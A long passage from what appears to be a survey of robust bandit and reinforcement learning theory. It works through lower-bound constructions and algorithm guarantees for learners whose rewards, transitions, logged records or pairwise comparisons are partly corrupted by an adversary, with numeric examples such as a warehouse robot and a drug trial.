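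- **Above Δ/2, the learner can fail.** Suppose the means are (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2. In a share Δ/2 of the rounds, chosen among those in which the better arm's reward is 1 and the other's is 0, the adversary swaps the two rewards. Each swap uses one unit of C∞, and both arms look like fair coins.

This matches the threshold of 2ε, since a gap of Δ is hidden when the average corruption per round is Δ/2.

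Above the threshold, the learner can still find a fairly good arm, which by the argument for random play is worse than the best by at most about 2C∞/T. The paper proves a similar guarantee for its algorithm, with larger constants. That algorithm can need fewer rounds than uniform play because it stops playing the weakest arms early. With a fixed schedule instead of random choices, the tolerable corruption falls by a factor of about the number of arms, ignoring constants.

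### Identifying the best median

If rewards have no upper limit, a single false reward can move an average by any amount. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, therefore look for the arm with the highest true median. In their example, a researcher surveys salaries in several departments to find the best-paid one, but some answers are false. If salaries range up to a million dollars and 10% of the answers are false, a department's mean can move by about $100,000. The median moves much less if most salaries are close to it.

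Altschuler and colleagues calculate exactly how far false rewards can shift the median. The shift is largest when the adversary places all of them on one side of the median. If a fraction ε of the rewards are false and all of these are very high, the observed median is the 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantile of the true distribution. That is the 52.6th percentile at ε = 5% and the 100th at ε = 1/2, the breakdown point. If the adversary can choose which rewards to replace, it can shift the median to the 55th percentile by replacing 5% of them.

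For Gaussian rewards, the 52.6th percentile lies 0.066σ above the median. Shifting one arm's median up and the other's down by this amount closes a gap of 0.13σ, which equals the total variation threshold. Given enough data, the sample median is therefore as robust as any method can be for these arms.

The effective gap is the true gap minus both shifts. Altschuler and colleagues argue that if it is zero or negative, no algorithm can do better than a coin toss, even with infinite data. Their argument assumes that the learner knows nothing about the shape of the reward distributions, so either arm could be the better one when the observed medians are equal. If the effective gap is positive, an elimination algorithm finds the best arm using on the order of one over the effective gap squared plays per arm, ignoring logarithmic factors and a fixed number of initial plays. They prove a matching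 lower bound for contamination below 1/15.

Contamination therefore slows learning even when it can't prevent the learner from identifying the best arm. With Gaussian noise and ε at 5%, a gap of 0.2σ shrinks to an effective gap of 0.068σ, so the learner needs about nine times as many plays as on clean data. With a gap of 0.14σ, it needs about 300 times as many.

The algorithm needs upper limits on ε and the spread of the rewards. The rewards must also not be too sparse around the median, or a small share of false rewards could shift the median a lot. Some faster algorithms for clean data don't carry over to contaminated data. They can drop the best arm if a nearly equal one remains, because the small losses add up to a small total. Under contamination, each comparison adds uncertainty, and the total can become large.

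If every arm has the same distribution of false rewards, contamination does not reverse the order of the observed medians, although two of them may become equal.

### When the difference lies in rare rewards

Comparing arms by their medians can mislead a learner that wants a high total reward. Suppose arm A gives 0 in about 95% of plays and 4.5 in the rest, while arm B gives 0 equally often and −4.5 in the rest. Both arms have a median of 0 and a standard deviation σ of about 1, but A's mean is higher by 0.47.

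With ε at 5%, the adversary can hide this difference completely. It gives A false rewards of −4.5 and B false rewards of 4.5, and the learner then sees 0 in 90% of plays, 4.5 in 5% and −4.5 in 5%, whichever arm it plays. The hidden gap is more than three times the 0.13σ for Gaussian noise. More generally, arms of this kind can hide a gap of

2σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε))

For small ε, this threshold shrinks only with the square root of ε. At 1% contamination it is 0.2σ, eight times the Gaussian threshold. The threshold is therefore much higher for a learner that knows only the variance of its rewards than for one that knows their noise is Gaussian.

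Basu and colleagues assume only that the variance is known. Their algorithm, HuberUCB, estimates each mean with a method that limits how far any one observation can pull the estimate. The guarantee requires this limit to be at least 4σ and ε to be below 1/5. Even with unlimited data, the confidence interval for a Gaussian arm then extends about 0.44σ in each direction at 5% contamination, compared with the unavoidable 0.066σ. The interval is wider partly because it must also hold for distributions with rare, large rewards.

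They derive their lower bounds from particular families of distributions and note that the bounds aren't tight. *CRIMED* (2023) provides a general lower bound on regret under unbounded random corruption and an algorithm with a suitable upper bound, both of which were missing from earlier work.

### A floor that grows with the length of an episode

In sequential decisions, one false transition can determine all the rewards that follow, so the lower bound on error also depends on the number of steps. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* considers an adversary that sees everything the learner does and can change any reward or next state in a fraction ε of the episodes. It proves that no algorithm can reliably find a policy whose value is within about Hε/2 of the best, where H is the number of steps and each step gives a reward of up to 1. The theorem uses discounted rewards,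 where a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H.

The proof uses two processes with three states:

1. The learner starts in a state with two actions. Each leads either to a goal, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or to a dead end, which gives 0.
2. The first action reaches the goal half the time in both processes. The second reaches it with probability (1 − ε)/2 in one process and (1 + ε)/2 in the other, so the best action differs between them.
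3. In the process where the second action is worse, the adversary sends the learner to the goal instead of the dead end in a share ε of the episodes in which it takes that action. The two processes now look the same.
4. The adversary stays within its limit in at least about half of the runs. In those runs, the learner picks the wrong action at least half the time in one of the processes. It therefore fails there with probability at least 1/4.

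The wrong action lowers the chance of reaching the goal by ε/2, which reduces total reward by about Hε/2. With 100 steps and 5% of episodes corrupted, the loss is about 2.5 out of a possible 100 per episode. The failure probability can be raised from 1/4 to nearly 1/2 by making the chances in step 2 differ by slightly less than ε, because the adversary then almost never exceeds its limit in a long run.

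Known guarantees are further from the lower bound here than for bandits. The paper shows that natural policy gradient, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps, finds a policy within order √ε of the best when false rewards stay between 0 and 1. The square root appears because corrupting a share ε of the episodes raises the squared error of the value estimates by order ε, and the loss depends on the error rather than its square. If false rewards can be any size, a version that filters out suspicious data achieves order ε^(1/4). At 1% contamination, ignoring other factors, the lower bound is 0.01 and the two guarantees are 0.1 and 0.32. Neither algorithm needs to know ε, but both need a starting distribution that covers the states a good policy visits.

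When the learner also has to explore, the guarantee weakens to order d²ε^(1/7) for d features. Even with only a few features, it is useless at 1% contamination. For small processes, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues from the previous section has a better dependence on ε. If the adversary corrupts one step in a share ε of the episodes, the algorithm's loss per episode is proportional to ε, but also to the number of state-action pairs.

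The paper also reports tests on six simulated robots, in which an adversary reversed the rewards in 1% of episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. A standard policy gradient method, TRPO, failed on all six, and with a multiplier of 100 it taught one robot to run backward. The filtered version performed about as well as TRPO did without an attack. The experiments used only three runs per setting and only this kind of attack, so they don't show how well the filter handles smaller, better disguised changes.

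## Logged data: how a small poisoned fraction is concentrated

In offline reinforcement learning, a learner chooses a policy using only records that someone else collected. Each record lists a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The approach suits fields such as medicine and driving, where records of human decisions are plentiful and trying an untested policy could kill people. Because the learner runs no trials, theorists measure its suboptimality, the difference in value between the best policy and the learned one, rather than its regret.

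The adversary reads the whole data set and replaces a share ε of the records with arbitrary ones. In Huber's model from the previous section, false rewards fall on the arms at random, so each arm receives about the same share. Here the adversary chooses which records to replace, so it can concentrate all the false ones on a single state-action pair. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Chen, Zhu and Sun, proves that this makes a suboptimality of order dHε unavoidable, where H is the number of steps per episode and d is the number of features, which is SA in a tabular process with S states and A actions. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same contamination model to logged human preferences, the subject of the next section.

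### One pair out of fifty

Suppose a warehouse robot can be in 10 places and has 5 actions, which makes 50 state-action pairs. The data set has 100,000 records, 2,000 for each pair, and the adversary can falsify a fraction ε = 1% of them, or 1,000 records. The adversary could spread these evenly and falsify 20 records per pair, or concentrate them on one pair and falsify half of its records.

The lower bound uses two worlds with the same transitions. An episode has 20 steps, and the robot can reach any place in at most two moves. In both worlds, waiting in Bay 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.25 at each step. In the first world, nothing else gives a reward. In the second, waiting in Bay 2 also gives a reward of 1, with probability 0.5.

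1. In the first world, the adversary does nothing. The data show about 500 rewards for Bay 1 and none elsewhere.
2. In the second world, about 1,000 of the 2,000 records for Bay 2 contain a reward. The adversary changes all of them to 0.
3. The learner now has the same data in both worlds. If it sends the robot to Bay 1, it loses 0.25 per step in the second world. If it chooses Bay 2, it loses 0.25 per step in the first.

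The robot has at least 18 steps left when it arrives, so the wrong choice loses about 4.5 in reward per episode. Collecting more data doesn't help, because with ten million records the adversary can falsify 100,000 of the 200,000 records for Bay 2.

In general, the reward probabilities are dε for the hidden pair and dε/2 for the visible one. Some pair accounts for at most 1/d of the N records, so the adversary must erase about dε × N/d = εN rewards, the most it can corrupt. The theorem lets the learner choose in advance how to distribute the records over the pairs, but any uneven distribution makes some pair even rarer. The adversary can plan the attack knowing only the distribution of the records.

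The proof doesn't quite establish the printed theorem. According to the theorem, no learner does better than the floor in more than a quarter of runs. The proof shows that the two data sets coincide in at least a quarter of runs, which implies failure in at least an eighth of runs in one of the worlds. Slightly smaller reward probabilities raise the failure rate to about half, as in the previous section's proof for episodes. The robot must also be able to repeat the hidden pair, which the proof doesn't ensure. At least half of the pairs in the proof's tree of states are repeatable, so choosing among those weakens the bound by a factor of 2.

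### Why the dimension matters here

Diakonikolas et al. and Lai et al. showed in 2016 that the error in estimating the mean of a random vector from contaminated data need not grow with the vector's length. Their results don't carry over to logged data because of how much each record reveals.

Suppose researchers take 50 blood measurements from each of 100,000 patients, and an adversary falsifies the records of 1,000 patients. Then 1% of the values for each measurement are false, because every patient contributes to all 50 averages. In the warehouse, each record contributes to only one of the 50 averages, so the adversary can raise the contamination of a single average to dε. When d is at least 1/ε (100 pairs at 1% contamination), the adversary can replace every record of one pair.

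Zhang and colleagues contrast their lower bound with a bound of order Hε, the best they knew of for online learning. The contrast is smaller if the online adversary observes actions, because the bound of order SA·C from the section on sequential decisions, with C = εT, also gives a loss proportional to SAε per episode.

The error no longer depends on the number of state-action pairs when the adversary can't choose which records to falsify. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) studies data from a single long run in which each reward is false with probability ε, whatever the state and action. It proves that the estimated values must have an error of order √ε when the true rewards have a finite variance but no upper limit. The proof needs only one state and one action.

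As in the previous section, the square root comes from rare, large rewards, but here the error adds up over many steps. When 1% of the logged rewards are 10 and the rest are 0, the true mean is about 0.1 if the large rewards are genuine and 0 if the adversary planted them. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value is 100 times the mean, so any estimate is wrong by at least about 5 in one of the two cases. The example has only one action, so the learner can't choose a wrong policy, and the bound applies only to the value estimate.

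### Altered moves

When the records cover every state-action pair, Zhang and colleagues come close to their lower bound with an algorithm that works backward from the last step. At each step, it uses robust regression to predict the reward plus the value of the next state, then picks the action with the highest prediction. Let ξ be the coverage of the least-covered direction in the feature space. In a tabular process, ξ is the share of records that belong to the rarest pair. With unlimited data, the remaining error is of order H³ε/ξ, which is at best H³dε because ξ is at most 1/d.

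The upper and lower bounds depend on d and ε in the same way but differ by a factor of H². In the warehouse example, the upper bound is 4,000, ignoring constants, although no policy can lose more than 20. The bound falls below 20 only when ε is less than 1 in 20,000, or fewer than five records in 100,000.

The lower bound uses only false rewards, which explains part of the difference. Suppose the adversary can falsify 10 of the 100,000 records, so ε is 0.01%. In the two-bay construction, the reward probabilities fall to 0.5% and 0.25%, and the learner loses about 0.05 per episode in one of the worlds.

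Now suppose the adversary can change next states. The robot starts at a gate with two levers. When a lever works, the robot enters a room that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step; otherwise it stays at the gate and can try again. Lever 1 works with probability 0.25% per pull in both worlds. Lever 2 never works in the first world and works with probability 0.5% per pull in the second. In the second world, about 10 of the 2,000 records for lever 2 show it working, and the adversary changes the next state in each to the gate.

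In the second world, pulling lever 2 throughout a 20-step episode earns about 0.92 on average and pulling lever 1 earns about 0.47, so the learner can lose about 0.45, nine times as much as in the two-bay version. The loss in this construction is of order dH²ε when dHε is below 1, because the robot gets a new chance at every step and each success earns reward for the rest of the episode. That leaves a factor of H between the bounds. The attack changes only next states, so it also fits the model in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the adversary can replace the reward and next state in a record but not the state or action.

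### Thin data and pessimism

Real logged data rarely covers everything evenly. If an action never appears in the data, no method can evaluate it, even without an adversary. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) uses this fact to prove a lower bound for clean data, using models that differ only in the rewards of actions missing from the data set.

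Covering every feature may not be enough either. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, gives a lower bound of order (d/2)^H records for data with good feature coverage. With ten features and ten steps, that is about ten million records. Zhang and colleagues avoid this bound by assuming that the transitions, as well as the values, are linear in the features.

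The usual remedy for thin data is pessimism. The learner subtracts a penalty from each estimate, larger where fewer records support it, and picks the action with the highest result. It then does about as well as the best policy that the data cover. The coefficient κ measures coverage. When each state-action pair is treated separately, κ is the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a pair to that pair's share of the records.

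The penalty must account for false records as well as noise. If a pair has a share ν of the records and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the adversary can move its average reward by up to ε/ν. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues instead use a penalty that grows as √(ε/ν). Robust regression keeps the average squared error over the data set at order ε, but all of that error can fall on a pair with share ν, whose squared error is then of order ε/ν.

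A simulation with three features, a million records and ε = 1% compared this penalty with an earlier one based on ε/ν. The earlier penalty was closer to the largest possible error when coverage was good, but it grew rapidly as one direction became rare, while the new penalty stayed bounded. The resulting suboptimality is proportional to √(κε) and the lower bound is proportional to ε. It is not known which of the two can be improved.

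Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, consider data with more features than records, where only s of the d features matter. Penalizing each state and action separately fails here because the learner doesn't know which features matter and the penalties become too large. Their algorithm is pessimistic without these penalties and has suboptimality of order H³√(sκε), with no polynomial factor of d. The number of state-action pairs can still enter through κ. In the warehouse data, κ is about 50 for a policy that spends nearly the whole episode on one pair. The rate also requires a regression method that is too slow in general. Their faster method has a squared error of order √ε instead of ε, which at 1% contamination is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

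### When nobody knows the share of false records

The penalty depends on ε, so the learner has to know ε or a good upper bound on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this requirement when coverage is poor.

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patient records. Drug A went to 1,000 patients, and all of them recovered. Drug B went to the other 99,000, and half recovered. If the data are clean, A is much better. But if an adversary could falsify 1% of the records, it could have changed all 1,000 of A's records from failure to recovery, and A may have cured nobody.

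A learner that allows only for noise subtracts about 0.05 from A's recovery rate and 0.005 from B's. If it also allows for 1% false records, it subtracts another 1 from A's rate and another 0.01 from B's.

| Penalty allows for | A's rate after penalty | B's rate after penalty | Choice | Loss if the data are clean | Loss if A's records are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.95 | 0.495 | A | 0 | 0.5 |
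| Noise and 1% false records | 0 | 0.485 | B | 0.5 | 0 |

The theorem covers every algorithm whose error on clean data shrinks to zero as the data set grows. Because the data could be clean, such an algorithm must eventually choose A, and it then loses 0.5 in the other world. Only the penalty on A protects against false records, so an algorithm that lets the penalty shrink to zero loses that protection. The stated bound holds in at least a quarter of runs.

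The damage depends on coverage. If a share p of patients received A, an adversary with 1% of the records can hide which drug is better when their recovery rates differ by 0.01/(2p), which is 0.05 if a tenth of the patients received A and 0.01 if half did. With good coverage, false records can't move any average far, so the learner needs neither a penalty nor the value of ε. The backward algorithm for well-covered data can therefore work without ε, provided its regression method doesn't need it either.

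A learner that knows ε = 1% would choose B. This choice loses 0.5 if the data are clean, but the learner's guarantee still holds because it is only relative to well-covered policies. Here κ is 100 for a policy that always gives A and about 1.01 for one that always gives B.

An online learner can ensure good coverage by giving each drug to half of the patients. Even if the adversary then uses its whole 1% on A, only 2% of A's records are false. This adds to the learner's regret, because half of the patients receive the worse drug during the trial.

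### A fixed budget in a growing data set

If a fixed share of records is false, some error remains however much data is collected, but the error caused by a fixed total amount of tampering shrinks toward zero as the data grows. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the adversary a total budget ζ over n episodes. Each change uses up budget according to how far it shifts the expected reward plus the value of the next state, so the same budget covers false rewards and false transitions. Total reward per episode is at most 1, and the tampering happens during data collection, so a false transition affects the rest of its episode.

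For linear processes whose data cover all directions about evenly, their algorithm has suboptimality of order

Hd^(3/2)/√n + dζ/n

when it knows ζ. They also prove a lower bound of order dζ/n, which holds even for a learner that knows ζ. The proof again hides the reward of the least-visited pair:

1. Each reward is 1/H, so an episode's total can't exceed 1. The hidden pair gives this reward with probability dζ/n.
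2. The data contain about nH/d visits to that pair, up to a constant.
3. Erasing its rewards costs about (1/H) × (dζ/n) × (nH/d) = ζ, which is the whole budget.
4. A learner that misses the pair loses on the order of dζ/n per episode, since it could have collected the reward at most of the H steps.

The horizon H cancels here, unlike in the lower bound of order dHε. The levers wouldn't give the adversary an extra factor of H here either, because the amount of corruption counted for each altered move depends on the reward that the move takes away.

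The table shows dζ/n, ignoring constants, for d = 50 and a budget ζ that stays at 100, grows as √n or grows in proportion to n.

| Episodes n | ζ = 100 | ζ = √n | ζ = n/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

When the corruption budget ζ is of order √n, the corruption term shrinks at the same rate as the error on clean data, so tampering doesn't change the order of the total error. For a million episodes, that is a budget of about 1,000. With any budget that grows more slowly than n, the corruption term still shrinks to zero, though it may take far more data.

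The algorithm reduces the weight of records from poorly covered parts of the data, as CW-OFUL does for linear bandits. Online, each weight depends only on earlier rounds, but offline it depends on all the other weights, so the algorithm recomputes them until no squared weight factor more than doubles in one pass. Ye and colleagues tested a neural-network version on three simulated robots with four kinds of tampering. Its average score was 2,213, compared with 1,084 without the weights. The results varied a lot between runs; on one robot with randomly altered dynamics, the mean score was 1,425 and the standard deviation was 1,660.

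The theory requires a known ζ, and Ye and colleagues leave the unknown case open. In their experiments they tuned the weighting parameter instead. They also suggest a default setting that assumes a budget of about √n. By analogy with online results, this default should keep the error at its clean-data order for any smaller budget. This is compatible with the impossibility result for unknown ε, because a budget of √n is a share of the data that shrinks to zero as n grows, while the adversary in the hospital example controls 1% of the records however many there are.

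## Learning from corrupted comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to score either one. A dueling bandit is a bandit problem with this kind of feedback. In each round, the learner shows a user two of its K options, such as two summaries of an article, and observes only which one the user prefers. The learner may also show the same option twice, but then it learns nothing from the answer.

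### The best option and the regret of a pair

Write P(a, b) for the probability that a user prefers a to b. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats each of the others with probability above 1/2. It need not exist, because users may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Borda score of an option is its average probability of beating another option picked at random. Some option always has the highest Borda score, but it need not be the Condorcet winner:

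| Option | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | | 95% | 70% |
| C | 45% | 5% | | 25% |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest Borda score because it beats C so often.

Many models avoid this conflict by giving each option a utility u and setting P(a, b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)). The link function σ, which turns a difference in utility into a probability, is increasing and satisfies σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. With the logistic link, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an option wins about 73% of its comparisons with an option whose utility is lower by 1.

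*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) defines the gap of an option as the Condorcet winner's probability of beating it, minus 1/2. The regret of a round is the average of the gaps of the two options compared. A round therefore has zero regret only when the learner compares the winner with itself, so every informative comparison adds regret.

### What a flipped comparison can hide

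Suppose users prefer option A to option B in 60% of comparisons in the A-world, and prefer B in 60% in the B-world. As with rewards of 0 or 1, the adversary can make the two worlds look the same by flipping each of the better option's wins with probability 1/6. Each flip uses one unit of budget, so a budget of C = 200 lasts about 2,000 comparisons.

If the learner shows A and B together, its regret is 0.05 in either world. If it shows A twice, its regret is 0 in the A-world and 0.1 in the B-world. The regrets in the two worlds add up to 0.1 for every pair, so over 2,000 rounds the learner's total regret is at least 100 in one of the worlds. This matches the C/2 lower bound from the ordinary masking argument, with the same caveat about chance variation in the number of flips.

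The adversary could also replace each outcome with a fair coin toss, which doesn't require knowing how strong the preference is. But this changes about half of the outcomes, so an adversary that can change 200 outcomes can do this for only about 400 comparisons.

### Corruption without a utility scale

Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, gave an algorithm that doesn't need to know the amount of corruption, C. Their adversary is action-blind because it sees the outcomes of all possible comparisons and flips some before the learner picks a pair. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, credit the 2021 paper with a lower bound proportional to C, the same order as in the two-option argument.

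Their upper bound is much larger. As Saha and Gaillard quote it, the corruption term is of order K²C/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. With ten options, gaps of 0.1 and 100 flips, this term is 100,000, the most any learner could lose in a million rounds.

Saha and Gaillard reduce the corruption term to 2C by turning the problem into two ordinary bandits. One copy of a bandit algorithm picks the first option of each pair, another picks the second, and each copy has a loss of 1 when its option loses the comparison. Exactly one copy loses in each round, so their losses add up to 1. If each copy had played the winner w against the other's choice, a or b, their expected losses would have added up to 2 − P(w, a) − P(w, b). The copies' combined regret is therefore P(w, a) + P(w, b) − 1, which is twice the regret of the pair, so the regret of the dueling learner is the average of the two copies' regrets.

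Each copy faces an opponent whose choices keep changing, so an algorithm designed only for fixed reward distributions would fail. Saha and Gaillard use Tsallis-INF, which also handles arbitrary rewards. In the example, their bound on the expected regret is about 6,300, of which corruption accounts for 200.

They count the budget differently from most papers, adding up the changes to all the comparisons the winner could have had in a round. An adversary that flips the winner's outcome against nine opponents uses nine units, although at most one of those comparisons takes place. The lower bound of C/2 still holds with this count because the adversary needs to alter only the comparison of A with B. The other eight options lose to A and B at the same rate in both worlds. The corruption term is therefore within a factor of 4 of the best possible.

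Saha and Gaillard also tested their algorithm on problems with ten options, flipping each outcome at random with probability 20% or 40%. It had the lowest regret of the five algorithms they compared. But random flips are a weak attack, because they pull every preference toward 1/2 without reversing any. Flipping 40% of outcomes at random turns a 60% preference into 52%, while an adversary that chooses which outcomes to flip can hide the preference completely by flipping 10% of them.

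*Attack and Defense on Dueling Bandits* (2025) studies the action-observing case, in which the adversary corrupts only the outcome of the selected pair.

### When no option beats all the others

*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) measures regret by Borda scores, because a Condorcet winner may not exist if preferences can change arbitrarily from round to round. The paper proves that the best achievable regret is of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithms, compared with √(KT) for ordinary bandits. With ten options and a million rounds, these two rates are about 21,500 and 3,200.

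The difference arises because the learner may have to compare options it already knows to be bad. Suppose A and B are equally good against each other, and A beats a weak option Z slightly more often than B does. Only comparisons with Z can show that A has the higher Borda score, and each one adds a constant amount to the regret. After m such comparisons, the learner's estimate of the gap between A and B can still be off by about 1/√m, which may add as much as T/√m to the regret over T rounds. The total regret, m + T/√m, is smallest when m is about T^(2/3).

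This result measures regret using the altered preferences. Using the fixed true preferences instead adds at most 2C∞, as for ordinary rewards. The same algorithm therefore has regret of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + C∞, provided the adversary fixes its changes in advance, as the theorem requires.

### Twenty possible winners

With a utility scale, the learner can handle very many options, because it only has to estimate d weights. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies this case and allows the options to change from round to round. The adversary sees the pair and the true answer before deciding whether to flip the answer. Regret is the sum of the utility lost on each option in the pair.

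They prove that every algorithm can have regret of order

(d√T + dC)/κ

where κ is the smallest slope of the link function. The dC term comes from d problems that the adversary makes look the same, as in the twenty-arm example with ordinary rewards. Each problem has d options, each with its own feature, and a different option is the winner in each. The winner has utility 1/4 and the others 0, and the link is σ(x) = 1/2 + x, so the winner is preferred in 75% of its comparisons and all other comparisons are fair coin tosses. The adversary replaces the outcome with a coin toss in the first C comparisons that involve the winner.

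With 20 options and C = 100, the counting argument from that example needs only 500 rounds, because each round shows two options. If the winner is drawn at random, then in at least half of the runs the learner shows it in at most 99 of those rounds. The learner loses 1/2 in each of the other 401 or more rounds, for a total loss of at least 200.

In the proof, every coin toss uses one unit of the adversary's budget, although half of the tosses leave the outcome unchanged. The adversary could instead hide the winner by flipping a third of its wins. This takes 0.25 flips per comparison on average, so the same budget could cover about four times as many comparisons.

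The factor 1/κ arises because a comparison provides little information when the link is nearly flat. A utility difference of x then shifts the probability of the outcome by only κx, so the adversary needs about κx flips per comparison to hide it, while the learner loses x for each wrong option. In the printed proof, Di and colleagues get this factor by scaling up the features, which violates their assumption that features have length at most 1. Scaling up the unknown weights instead gives the same result.

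RCDB matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when given C. It adapts CW-OFUL's weighting to comparisons, giving less weight to those where the estimate is uncertain in the direction of the difference between the two options' features.

For the logistic link, κ shrinks exponentially with the range of utilities. 1/κ is about 9.5 for utilities between −1 and 1, and about 405 for utilities between −3 and 3. A second algorithm removes κ from the √T term, because a good learner mostly compares options of similar utility, where the logistic curve is steep. With 20 features, a million rounds, 100 flips and utilities between −1 and 1, its bound is about 79,000, compared with 210,000 for RCDB, ignoring constants. But the bound has an extra term of order 1/κ² that doesn't grow with T. For utilities between −3 and 3, that term is about 590 million, which makes the bound uninformative because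 no learner could lose more than 12 million.

The corruption term still contains 1/κ, and it is unclear whether the logistic link requires this factor. The lower bound uses a link that is equally flat everywhere. With a logistic link, an adversary can hide a preference by flipping at most half of the comparisons on average. Masking alone therefore forces a loss that grows with the range of utilities, but not exponentially as 1/κ does.

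*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) extends the lower bound to answers that arrive late. An adversary with a total delay budget Λ can keep the learner without answers for about √Λ rounds by delaying the first answer √Λ rounds, the second √Λ − 1 rounds, and so on. This adds a term of order √(dΛ)/κ to the bound.

### Errors that fade over time

Flips are a pessimistic model of ordinary users, whose mistakes tend to shrink as they learn what they like. Cheng and colleagues therefore model an error as a shift in the utility difference before the user answers, and limit the shift in round t to a constant times t^(ρ−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1. The total error over T rounds is at most of order T^ρ. With ρ = 0.75 and a constant of 1, the limit is 0.1 in round 10,000 and 0.032 in round 1,000,000, and the total over the million rounds is at most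 about 42,000.

They prove that regret must still grow as max(√T, T^ρ), even if the learner knows ρ. An adversary with a total budget of T^ρ and no limit per round can force the same growth in T.

The usual masking proof fixes the gap and has the adversary hide it until the budget runs out. Here, the adversary can hide a gap of 0.1 only until round 10,000, however long the run, because after that the permitted errors are too small. This forces a loss of only about 1,000, whereas T^ρ is 31,600 for a million rounds.

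Cheng and colleagues instead bound the regret using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from observations. They choose errors that make this divergence zero between problems whose difference shrinks as T grows. The errors again mask the difference, but here it is small enough to mask in every round.

In the following single-feature version, each action a lies between −β and β and has utility θa − a²/2, where θ is either β or −β. The best action is a = θ.

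1. When the learner compares a with a′, the error cancels the part of the utility difference that depends on θ, which is θ(a − a′). This is at most 2β².
2. Set 2β² = T^(ρ−1), or 0.032 for a million rounds. The limit on the error never falls below this, so the adversary can cancel θ in every round.
3. The learner's observations no longer depend on θ. An action a loses (a − θ)²/2, which is at least β²/2 when averaged over the two values of θ.
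4. Two actions lose at least β² = 0.0158 per round, or 15,800 over the run, which is T^ρ/2.

The action set is as small as the hidden difference, so β can be 0.126 although the largest permitted error in the last round is 0.032.

Cheng and colleagues also claim a factor of d in the lower bound, but this factor is less secure. Their proof counts the error the adversary needs to hide one component of θ at a time. Hiding all d at once can take an error d times as large, and accounting for this leaves a bound of T^ρ. For linear utilities, they first prove the bound for a learner that observes rewards directly. In that setting, the factor of d conflicts with the guarantee of Liu and colleagues when d is large. Their algorithm loses only √d·C∞, up to logarithms, and C∞ is of order T^ρ because the limit on errors applies to every action.

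For smooth utility functions with a single curved peak, Cheng and colleagues give an algorithm, RoSMID, whose regret is of order d·max(√T, T^ρ), up to logarithmic factors, when it is given ρ. It takes smaller learning steps when ρ is larger. Whether any algorithm can match this rate when the errors don't fade remains open.

### When the learner doesn't know the number of flips

The conflict between clean regret and robustness also arises when learning from comparisons. If a learner's clean regret over a million rounds is at most 1,500 when users prefer A to B 60% of the time, it shows B in at most 30,000 of those rounds on average. When users instead prefer B 60% of the time, an adversary can hide this by flipping about 6,000 comparisons, and the learner's regret is then about 97,000.

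Di and colleagues handle an unknown budget by choosing a tolerance in advance, as He and colleagues do for ordinary rewards, and their guarantee is the same apart from a factor of 1/κ. The COBE method doesn't help here because, as *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* points out, it requires the adversary to choose the corruption before the method randomly picks which copy of the algorithm to run.

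A curved utility function lets the learner tolerate more corruption. An action at distance x from the peak loses on the order of x², but the adversary must shift the comparison by order x to hide where the peak is. If the regret without corruption over T rounds is R₀, the distances add up to at most order √(T·R₀) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and a corruption budget of that size is enough to mislead the learner for the whole run. With a million rounds and R₀ = 1,000, this budget is about 31,600, compared with about 1,000 when losses grow in proportion to distance.

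RoSMID reaches this limit. Cheng and colleagues show that, for any α from 1/2 up to 1, a suitable step size gives it clean regret of order T^α, and regret that grows more slowly than T when total corruption is of lower order than T^((1+α)/2) = √(T·T^α). They also prove that with this step size its clean regret is at least of order T^α on some problem, so the extra protection does increase regret when there is no corruption.

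### Logged comparisons

When the comparisons come from a fixed data set, the adversary can concentrate its flips on one pair, as with other logged data. Suppose a data set has 100,000 comparisons among ten answers, spread evenly over the 45 possible pairs, and an adversary can flip 1% of them. Each pair has about 2,200 comparisons, so 1,000 flips can shift one pair's win rate by 45 percentage points, enough to make a 95% preference for one answer look like a tie.

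A utility scale limits the damage, because A's comparisons with the other eight answers also give evidence of its quality. The adversary has to alter all nine of an answer's pairs, which contain 20,000 comparisons, to make it look the same as nine equal answers with lower utility. With 1,000 flips, it can hide a preference of at most 55%. The largest difference in utility it can hide falls from 2.9 to 0.2 on the logistic scale.

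This protection depends on the utility model being right. If users' preferences don't follow a single scale, the learner may have to rely on direct comparisons of A with B alone, and the adversary needs to corrupt only those.

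## Information and assumptions that lift the bounds

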